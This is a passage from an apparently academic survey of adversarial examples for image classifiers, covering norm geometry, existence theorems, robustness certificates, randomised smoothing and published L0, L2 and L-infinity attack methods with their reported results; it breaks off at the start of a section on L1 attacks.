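Lq is the dual norm of Lp. L2 is its own dual, L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L0 has no dual norm because it isn't a norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the rule from Hölder's inequality, which bounds g·δ by ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p. The rule doesn't include the limits on pixel values, so it can overstate what an attacker can do to an image with values near 0 or 1.

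The same rule gives the distance from an image to a linear decision boundary. If the boundary is the surface where w·x + b = 0, the smallest perturbation that reaches it has size |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. For the toy classifier in the first section, dog leads cat by 534.7 points, and the weights of the difference are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. These are the distances on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Measure | Dual norm of the weights | Distance by the formula | Distance within the pixel range |
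|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.0 | 267.4 | 267.4 |
| L2 | 3.60 | 148.7 | 165.5 |
| L-infinity | 7.1 | 75.3 | 108.9 |
| L0 | none | none | 2 pixels |

Under the L-infinity formula, the attacker would darken the first and third pixels by 75.3, but their values are only 56 and 24. The attacker therefore has to change the other two pixels more, which raises the distance to 108.9. In general, the formula gives a lower limit on the true distance.

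A neural network's gradient at an image gives a linear approximation that holds near that image. Applying the L-infinity rule to the gradient of the loss produces the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool, another attack, repeatedly applies the distance formula to linear approximations of the network.

### Which norm allows the most damage

The gains depend heavily on how a model's sensitivity is spread over the coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates. A linear score with gradient (1, 1, …, 1) is equally sensitive to all of them, while one with gradient (1, 0, …, 0) depends only on the first.

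| Budget | Gain with gradient (1, 1, …, 1) | Gain with gradient (1, 0, …, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 96.4 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| L0, one coordinate | at most 1 | at most 1 |

When the gradient is evenly spread, the L-infinity attacker gains the most and the L0 attacker the least. The order reverses for the concentrated gradient if the L0 attacker finds the coordinate at 0. If a gradient has m equal entries and zeros elsewhere, the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a larger gain than the L2 budget of 0.5 once m reaches 255. Which of these budgets is more dangerous therefore depends on the model.

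At least for linear models, training against L-infinity attacks may leave a classifier more exposed to L0 attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied logistic regression, which turns a linear score into the probability of one of two classes. They showed that training it on the worst L-infinity perturbations amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the correct class's lead on every training image, which encourages weights with a small L1 norm. Among weight vectors of equal L2 length, the L1 norm is smallest when all the weight is on one coordinate, which is also when an L0 attacker can gain most by changing a single pixel.

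### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. Researchers had previously suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. If a linear score has n weights with an average magnitude of m, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the score by εmn. The size of the perturbation does not depend on the number of coordinates n, but its effect grows with n. For example, with an average magnitude of 0.01, changing every coordinate by one brightness level can move the score by 0.12 on a 32 × 32 colour image and by 5.9 on a 224 × 224 one.

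This also explains how a classifier can tolerate noise and still fail under attack. If each coordinate moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects on the score cancel. With the gradient (1, 1, …, 1), the score typically changes by about 1.7, compared with 96.4 when the attacker chooses the signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the sign perturbation is exactly the worst one in the L-infinity ball, apart from clipping. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They suggested that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Perturbations computed from the linear approximation reliably fooled a wide variety of networks, which supports the explanation but doesn't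 rule out other causes.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a reason for measuring perturbations with L-infinity. An 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes that the camera or the file would have discarded, so its label should stay the same when every coordinate changes by less than that precision. This condition limits the largest change to any coordinate, which L-infinity measures.

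The argument justifies only very small budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for handwritten digits, which is about 64 brightness levels. They defended this instead by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them after such a change. That defence depends on what the image shows and doesn't carry over to photographs, where much smaller differences in brightness can matter.

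One weakness of the linear explanation is that εmn grows with n only if the average weight m stays the same. Suppose we double the width and height of a digit image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and give each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight. Every score stays the same. The number of coordinates n is four times as large, but m is a quarter of what it was, so an L-infinity attacker gains nothing.

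Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a more general result about enlarged digits in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). If every possible classifier for the original digits is vulnerable at some L2 budget, then every classifier for digits b times as wide and high is vulnerable at b times that budget, and the reverse also holds. The budget grows by a factor of b only because the L2 norm of the whole image does. In their experiments, ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew. They attributed this to the training method, since the theorem rules out any fundamental effect of resolution here.

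A large gain also isn't enough to change a label if the classifier's lead is larger. Suppose the coordinates of "dark" images are random values between 0 and 0.5, and those of "bright" images are between 0.5 and 1. A classifier adds up all 3,072 coordinates and labels the image "bright" if the total exceeds 1,536. Its gradient is (1, 1, …, 1), the one for which an L-infinity attacker gains most. Yet a typical dark image has a total of 768, and an attack at 8/255 raises this by only 96.4. To change the label, the attacker would need to raise each coordinate by about 0.25.

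Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation concerns networks as people usually train them. They didn't claim that every network must behave this way, and they pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training image. A linear model can't do this while still giving different images different scores.

### Proofs that adversarial examples exist

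Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether there are limits that no classifier can escape. Their main theorems apply to every classifier that gives each point in the box [0,1]^n a label, whether or not it is linear. They make two assumptions about a class c:

- The classifier gives the label c to at most half of the box by volume. At most one class can fail this condition.
- The images of the class follow a probability distribution whose density never exceeds a number U_c. If the images are spread evenly over the whole box, U_c is 1. The more tightly they cluster, the larger U_c becomes.

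Take a random image from the class. Under L2, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within ε, is at least

1 − U_c × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For L0, where ε is the number of coordinates the attacker may change, the corresponding bound is

1 − 2U_c × exp(−ε²/n)

The proof starts with the part of the box that the classifier does not label c, which fills at least half the volume. Shafahi and colleagues expand this part by adding every point within distance ε of it under the chosen norm. Isoperimetric inequalities, which give a minimum for how much a set grows when expanded, guarantee that the expanded set covers nearly the whole box. Only images outside the expanded set are safe, and the density of the class is at most U_c, so the probability that an image from the class is safe is at most U_c times the small volume outside the set.

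For U_c = 1, the most favourable case for the attacker, the table shows the budget at which the theorems guarantee that at least 95% of a class is vulnerable or already misclassified.

| Measure | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 29.6 | 207 |
| L2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| L-infinity | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| L0 (coordinates) | 107 | 746 |

An L2 perturbation of 0.53 is enough for both image sizes, although opposite corners of the box are 55.4 apart for the smaller image and 388 apart for the larger one. The L0 attacker has to change 3.5% of the coordinates in the smaller image and 0.5% in the larger one. The theorem is almost uninformative for L-infinity, because a budget of 0.5 can already turn every image grey. For budgets below about 0.14, or 36/255, the formula gives a negative probability.

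A better proof would not remove this weakness. Suppose a classifier labels images by whether one coordinate is above or below 0.5. If the images of a class are spread evenly over one half of the box, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach the boundary from only 6.3% of them. Shafahi and colleagues likewise note that some sets grow almost as slowly under L-infinity as their bound allows. They also give a sharper version for labels that the classifier assigns to only a small part of the box. If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the volume, and the classifier assigns that class's label to no more than a thousandth, the sharper version guarantees that at least about 23% of the class's images are misclassified or vulnerable at 8/255.

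A stronger L-infinity result can be proved for images on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. With 3,072 coordinates and an evenly spread class, at least 98.7% of the images are misclassified or vulnerable at a budget of 0.05. But a typical coordinate on this sphere is only about 0.018 in size, so 0.05 is a large L-infinity change.

### Do the assumptions fit photographs?

U_c is 1 only when the images are spread evenly over the box, and such images look like static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images of a class cluster in a tiny part of the box and U_c is much larger.

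Even mild clustering greatly weakens the theorems. In the dark and bright example above, each class uses half the range of every coordinate, so it fills 1/2^3072 of the box, and U_c is 2^3072, or about 10^925. The L2 theorem then guarantees nothing until the budget reaches 18.4, an average change of a third of the full range. The L0 theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker can change about 2,560 of the 3,072 coordinates. These limits are consistent with the brightness classifier, whose boundary is about 13.9 from a typical dark image in L2.

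Nobody knows U_c for real photographs. If the photographs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the box, their density is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and applying the theorems to the noisy images. The density is then finite but could still be enormous.

Shafahi and colleagues compared two datasets to see whether clustering matters in practice. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Since the dimensions are almost equal, they attributed the difference largely to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to a smaller U_c. The comparison is suggestive, but the datasets also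 differ in other ways, such as colour and how hard they are to classify.

The theorems also define an attack as successful whenever the new label differs from the class of the original image. This is the corrupted-instance definition from the first section, so some of the guaranteed "adversarial examples" could be images whose true label has changed. Zhao calls similar results for spheres a warning about geometry and says they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

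### Certificates from a score margin

A certificate applies to one classifier and one image. The simplest kind needs two numbers. The margin q(x) is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the logits can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the list of logits by at most L × d, with both distances measured in the same norm. The label can't change as long as

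‖δ‖_p < q(x) / (cL), with c = 2^((p−1)/p)

The constant c is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L-infinity. The margin is the difference between two logits, so its gradient with respect to them is (1, −1), and c is the dual norm of that gradient. A network with an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 0.7 has a certified radius of 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49.

It is hard to find a small enough L. One can limit how much each layer stretches distances and multiply the limits together, but ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, even if the network stretches distances far less on real inputs. The certificate is still valid, but its radius may be too small to be useful. Designers can instead build networks that keep L at 1, though these are usually less accurate on clean images.

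*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to detect attacks. An attacker has to use part of the budget to overcome the original margin, q(x), and can use only the rest to create a margin for the wrong label, so the new margin is at most cLε − q(x). A detector that refuses every image with a margin below cLε will therefore catch every successful attack within the budget, but it will also refuse clean images with small margins. On a network built to have L = 1, with an L2 budget of 0.5, it refused 35–41% of clean images.

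For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate near each image, and the guarantee holds only when this estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 0.5, their two detectors refused every successful attack in the test and formally certified 79% and 83% of those refusals, but they also refused about 93% of clean images. Results were better on a pretrained ImageNet network at the same budget, where one detector refused 99.3% of successful attacks and 32.8% of clean images, with a formal certificate for 80.4% of the attacks.

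Zhang and colleagues then extended the method to L-infinity on the CIFAR-10 network. At a budget of 1.5/255, the detector caught 99.5% of attacks but refused 80% of clean images. At 2/255, it caught all attacks but refused 90.5% of clean images. They attribute the false alarms to the larger Lipschitz constant under L-infinity. For example, a function with gradient (1, 1, …, 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 55.4 under L2 and 3,072 under L-infinity.

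These false-alarm rates are close to what the L2 detector would give on an L2 ball large enough to contain the L-infinity ball. For 1.5/255, that ball has a radius of 0.33, and the L2 detector refused 75.8% of clean images at 0.3. For 2/255, the radius is 0.43, which lies between the tested budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, where the rates were 75.8% and 93.6%. Working directly in L-infinity therefore seems to have gained little here.

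Other certificates suit L-infinity better. Zhao describes methods that start with an interval for every coordinate, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and work out which values each later unit in the network could take. For a single linear unit the resulting interval is exact, and the unit's value can move by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. Over many layers the intervals usually become too wide, because they include combinations of values that no real image could produce. The proof holds if the correct label has the highest score for all these combinations, but the network may be robust even when the proof fails.

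### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, which adds random noise to the image many times, asks f for a label each time and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much robustness this guarantees when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f returns the top label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, the new classifier keeps its label within an L2 radius of

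R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For example, if σ is 0.5, the top label appears 90% of the time, and no other label appears more than 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

In the proof for two classes, the worst classifier that fits the known probability p_A is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the image towards that boundary by a distance d lowers the probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because this worst case can occur, no larger radius can be proved from the probabilities alone. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the perturbations covered form exactly an L2 ball. When f is linear, the radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

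In practice one has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues ran each image through the network with 100,000 samples of noise and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

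The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The last two columns convert the L2 radius into guarantees for the other norms.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy (2019) | L-infinity budget it covers | Whole pixels an attacker may recolour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33/255 | 0 |
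| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66/255 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.31/255 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.97/255 | 2 |

The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius R has radius R/√n, where √n is the factor from the previous section. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so √n is about 388, and an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.0026, or 0.66/255. That is less than one brightness level, so the L-infinity guarantee covers no 8-bit image except the original.

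The conversion to L0 is more favourable. Changing one pixel has an L2 size of at most 1.73, so the 2019 classifier had a guarantee against any change to a single pixel for 19% of the test images.

### Can other kinds of noise do better?

Gaussian noise protects against L2 perturbations, so Cohen and colleagues suggested that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that the best shape for the noise is the Wulff crystal of the set of allowed perturbations. If that set is an L1 ball, for example, the best shape is a cube. The result applies to inputs whose top label has a probability close to one half, and does not establish which noise is best when that probability is higher.

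Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if noise guarantees L-infinity robustness for every possible base classifier f, its variance in almost every coordinate must grow in proportion to n. Such noise has to make the original and perturbed images nearly indistinguishable, since otherwise some f could tell them apart. An L-infinity attacker can move the image to a corner of the ball, at an L2 distance of ε√n, so the noise has to hide a shift of that length. For L1 and L2, the variance can stay constant as n grows.

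Their bound contains explicit constants, so we can calculate the minimum noise for a given image size. Suppose we want the smoothed classifier to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 whenever the top label leads the next by at least 0.5 in probability. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the root-mean-square noise per coordinate must be at least 0.61, which is more than half the full brightness range of 1. On a 32 × 32 image, the minimum is only 0.087. Gaussian noise with the formula of Cohen and colleagues would need standard deviations of about 18 and 2.6. Blum and colleagues describe the Gaussian method as almost optimal because the noise it needs and the lower bound both grow with √n, but the two still differ by a factor of about 30, so better noise might exist.

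*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on dimension for norms with p above 2. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described converting L2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing as a state-of-the-art way to certify L-infinity robustness. These limits don't apply to certificates that use a particular network's weights, such as those from the interval method.

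With Gaussian noise, the upper limit on the certified L2 radius is roughly 5σ, whatever the size of the image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes instead that the radius shrinks as images grow, because the limit it quotes contains the factor 5/√n. But the other factor in that limit is the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n for Gaussian noise, so the two square roots cancel. Cohen and colleagues argue that large images can even have larger certified radii, because their content remains recognisable under stronger noise.

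### Certificates for L0

Blum and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2019) with certificates for L0 that use discrete noise, which replaces some values and leaves others untouched. In a simple version, the smoothed classifier keeps each coordinate with a probability of 5% and otherwise replaces it with a random value. If an attacker has changed five coordinates, the noise replaces all five with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, which removes the attack's effect. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 23 percentage points. If the top label leads the next by more than 46 points, it stays on top whatever the attacker does to the five coordinates.

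The number of coordinates in the image doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects how much information the classifier receives. Keeping 5% of the coordinates leaves about 154 original values in a 32 × 32 colour image and about 7,500 in a 224 × 224 one. The same L0 guarantee may therefore be easier to obtain on large images, while the L-infinity guarantee from smoothing becomes harder to obtain.

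## Attack experiments on undefended classifiers

A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. A failed attack doesn't establish either limit (see the first section).

An undefended classifier is a network trained only to label ordinary images correctly. Researchers usually attack such networks with full access, so they can compute the gradient of every logit with respect to every input coordinate. How they use these gradients depends on the norm.

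### L-infinity attacks

The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by the full budget ε, which is the best possible attack on a linear score (see the previous section). To aim at a target label t, the attacker steps against the gradient of a loss that is low when t has a high score:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇loss_t(x))

A single-step attack needs only one gradient, but a neural network is not exactly linear, so the best direction can change as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack, works the same way but usually starts from a random point in the norm ball.

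After each step, the attacker has to bring the image back inside the norm ball and the range of valid pixel values. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker clips each coordinate separately. For example, if a coordinate starts at 0.02 and the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), the attacker resets values above 0.051 to 0.051. The budget alone would allow values down to −0.011, but pixel values can't be negative, so the attacker resets anything below 0 to 0. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its L2 norm exceeds the budget, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less for the others.

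The smaller steps help most when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner tested the single-step and iterative versions on Inception v3, an undefended photo classifier, and searched for the smallest budget at which each succeeded. When the target label was chosen at random, the single-step version succeeded on 2% of images at any budget, while the iterative version succeeded on 99%.

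For their own attack, they first tried to minimise the L-infinity norm directly by gradient descent, together with a term that favours the target label. This worked poorly because the norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose two coordinates have changed by 0.500 and 0.499. The norm's gradient reduces the first change but has no effect on the second, which may rise to 0.501 on the next step. The search can then alternate between the two without making progress.

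The attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, so that all the large changes shrink together. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again, and it stops when it fails. Getting τ below 0.01 takes 44 reductions.

### L2 attacks

The squared L2 norm is easier to minimise because it is smooth. Its gradient is 2δ, which pulls every changed coordinate back towards its original value in proportion to its change.

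Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the network's loss for the target label, where δ is the perturbation and the constant c determines how much its size counts. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients and has a version that keeps each coordinate within set limits. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces the target label.

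DeepFool repeatedly moves the image to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier, and any wrong label counts as success. According to Carlini and Wagner, it finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS, but it stops at the first one it reaches without then shortening the perturbation.

The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the idea of a weighted sum but replaces the loss with a gap between logits:

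minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(the highest other logit − the target's logit, −κ)

Suppose κ is 0, the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5. Then f is 3, and reducing it narrows the gap between the two logits. Once the target's logit matches the highest other logit, f stays at 0 and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. Gradient descent then shrinks the perturbation until the target's logit starts to drop below the highest other logit again. A larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which gives a more confident wrong label but requires a larger perturbation.

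Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective function f on MNIST digits, using random targets. Attacks that used the gap between logits succeeded on every image, but only 44% succeeded when the gap was computed from softmax probabilities. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss that earlier attacks had used, also succeeded every time, but with 25% higher average distortion than the logit gap.

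They trace the weakness of cross-entropy to the softmax function. Near the original image, the target's probability is close to 0 and hardly responds to small changes. The average gradient of the cross-entropy term there was about one millionth, compared with one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the attack should be keeping the perturbation small. The target's logit changes almost linearly between the two images, so a single value of c can work throughout. (This also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.)

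The attack still has to find a suitable c for each image. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger perturbations than necessary. In these comparisons, Carlini and Wagner used binary search to try 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

Pixel values must also stay within their allowed range. Clipping the image after every step interferes with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. An attack can instead let the search move freely and clip the image only before it enters the network. But if the search pushes a coordinate to 1.3, the network receives 1, just as it would at 1.29, so the gradient is zero and the coordinate gets stuck. The tanh change of variables from the first section avoids this because tanh levels off gradually.

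The change of variables made less difference than the choice of f. With the logit gap as f, clipping before the network raised the average distortion by 18% compared with the tanh version, while clipping after every step lowered it by 2%. All three methods succeeded on every image.

### L0 attacks

An L0 attacker has to decide which pixels to change and how to change them. There are more than 10^176 ways to choose 48 pixels from a 299 × 299 image. Plain gradient descent doesn't help with this choice, because the L0 count has no slope to follow (see the second section).

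The Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues starts from the original image and changes pixels two at a time. For each pair, it uses gradients to estimate α, the effect of changing both pixels on the target class's logit, and β, the combined effect on all the other logits. Among the pairs that raise the target's logit and lower the others' combined total, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. For example, it would pick a pair with α = 3 and β = −2, which scores 6, over one with α = 4 and β = −1, which scores 4. It then sets the chosen pair's values to black or full intensity and repeats the process.

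Searching over pairs makes the attack too slow for large images. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so each step would have to consider about 7 × 10^10 pairs. When Carlini and Wagner removed the search over pairs, the attack's success rate fell sharply, so they recorded it as failing on every photograph.

Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, then estimates how much each pixel contributed to the wrong label by multiplying the size of its change by the gradient there. It restores the least useful pixel to its original value, excludes it from further changes, and repeats the process until the L2 attack fails with the pixels that remain. Removing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave L0 counts 1.5 times as high. The final set of pixels is not necessarily the smallest possible.

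Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, limited the attacker to changing a single pixel. Each candidate change is five numbers: the pixel's row and column and its new red, green and blue values. They searched with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidates from a population into new ones and keeps those that work better. This method uses only the network's outputs, so the lack of a useful gradient for L0 doesn't matter. But it checks only a small fraction of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a 32 × 32 colour image, so a failed search doesn't prove that no one-pixel attack exists.

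σ-zero makes the L0 count smooth, as the second section described, so that gradient descent can reduce it. The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of a sum of two terms: the smooth count, divided by the number of coordinates, and a loss that is zero only when the label is wrong.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, take a step and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
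3. Set every change smaller than a threshold back to exactly zero.
4. Raise the threshold if the image now has a wrong label, and lower it otherwise.
5. Reduce the step size and repeat, keeping the successful perturbation with the fewest changed coordinates.

The third step is essential. *σ-zero* reports that, in tests with parts of the attack removed, the smooth count alone led the search to make small changes to every coordinate.

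The paper ran five attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same undefended network, a ResNet-18.

| Attack | Median coordinates changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net attack (designed for L1) | 460 | 4.1 |
| Voting folded Gaussian attack | 14 | 1.2 |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 12 | 0.7 |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack, started from an image that already has a wrong label | 7 | 232 |
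| σ-zero | 5 | 1.2 |

The network and its decision boundaries are the same in every row, so the median fell from 460 to 5 entirely because the search improved. The true median may be even lower.

A median of 5 also makes the network look more fragile than it is on the images it labels correctly. *σ-zero* counts zero changes for any image the network already mislabels, and ResNet-18 mislabels roughly 30% of ImageNet photographs. If that rate holds for this sample, about 71% of the correctly labelled images needed at least 5 changed coordinates.

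### What Carlini and Wagner measured

The next table gives Carlini and Wagner's results for random targets on two small undefended networks. L0 here counts changed pixels. The perturbation sizes are averages over the successful attacks, and the success rate is 100% where the table lists no rate.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Saliency map, using logits | 56 | 58 |
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 |
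| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51% success) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares its L2 attack with DeepFool. DeepFool doesn't aim for a particular label, so the comparison uses the L2 attack's results for the wrong label that was easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between the original and altered images was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for the paper's attack.

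Carlini and Wagner's attacks improved on earlier ones by a large margin for L0 and L2 but a small one for L-infinity. They write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every norm and dataset, but for the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, the iterative sign method found closer ones, with an average L-infinity distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for their attack.

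Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment by Papernot and colleagues, who had started from a black image and used the saliency map to make a network classify it as each digit in turn. In the original, people could clearly recognise the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the altered images. When Carlini and Wagner used their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. The recognisable shapes had therefore come from the weaker attack, and the network could assign those labels without them.

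For larger images, they attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. All the attacks in the table succeeded on every image. The network is now old, and these figures, first published in 2016, are mainly of historical interest.

| Average size | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
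| L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the easiest and hardest targets from 100 randomly chosen labels out of the 1,000. If they had tried every label, the untargeted figures could only have been the same or lower, and the hardest-target figures the same or higher.

A 299 × 299 image has 89,401 pixels, so 48 pixels are 0.05% of the image. The random targets required changing 0.46% of the pixels, and the least likely targets required changing 5.8%.

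The L2 sizes are also small for images this large. In an 8-bit file, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.32 can change at most 6,658 of the 268,203 coordinates, or 2.5%.

One brightness level is about 0.0039, so the untargeted L-infinity attacks changed each value by about one level, the lowest-bit change mentioned in the first section. Carlini and Wagner write that this change would be impossible to see and that it can produce any desired label. But one level can't have been enough for every image and target, because random targets took about 1.5 levels on average and the least likely targets about 2.6.

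Changing a value by one level also differs slightly from flipping its lowest bit. A flip raises even values and lowers odd ones, so it turns 100 into 101 but never into 99, whereas an L-infinity budget of one level allows both.

An 8-bit image can't change by less than one level, so 0.004 is close to the smallest average any attack could achieve. The fast and iterative sign methods also averaged 0.004 on untargeted attacks. L-infinity distances this small don't distinguish the three attacks, and they would be the same if the network's true boundaries were much closer to the images.

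### Comparing attacks under the same conditions

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but these papers test on different networks and allow different amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, and each set included one undefended network.

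For attacks that need a fixed budget, a search doubled the budget after each failure or halved it after each success until it had bracketed the smallest successful budget, then narrowed the range by binary search. The 2,000 passes were spread over the ten steps of this search.

For every image, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the attacks, and scored each attack by how close it came to these records. Their definition uses the area under a curve of accuracy against budget. For images that the network labels correctly, it is equivalent to

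score = (E − the attack's average size) / (E − the average record)

Here E is the largest record, and a failed attack or a perturbation larger than E counts as E. Suppose the records for three images are 2, 4 and 10, and an attack finds perturbations of size 3, 6 and 12. E is 10, so the 12 counts as 10. The attack's average is then 6.33 and the average record is 5.33, so the score is (10 − 6.33)/(10 − 5.33), or 79%.

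E depends on the image that is hardest to attack, so an attack can score high even if its perturbations on other images are much larger than the records. If the records are typically 5% of E, an attack whose perturbations are twice as large still scores about 95%. The score also doesn't measure how far the records are from the true minimum.

σ-zero came first for L0, with average scores of 98.4% on the CIFAR-10 networks and 99.8% on the ImageNet ones. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network alone, it scored 97.2%, the fast minimum-norm attack 87.5% and the lowest-scoring L0 attack 28.4%. For L-infinity, the leader was a version of automatic projected gradient descent (APGD), which adjusts its own step size and forms part of the AutoAttack test suite. It scored 97.6% and 99.2%. No attack matched all the records, so running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation gives a better upper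 limit than any one of them.

Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, so the size of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the winners used a fixed step size. Older attacks tended to do worse. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, and Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack scored 62.5%. The limit of 2,000 passes puts attacks like Carlini and Wagner's at a disadvantage, because they rely on long searches.

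Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. Cinà and colleagues found that the original L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarted the attack five times at each budget and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, two implementations of APGD for L2, which had different default loss functions, scored 95.9% and 36.2%. A low success rate in an experiment may therefore be due to the software settings rather than the network.

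### How concentrated an L1 attack has to be

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks need to make large changes to single coordinates. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one coordinate.

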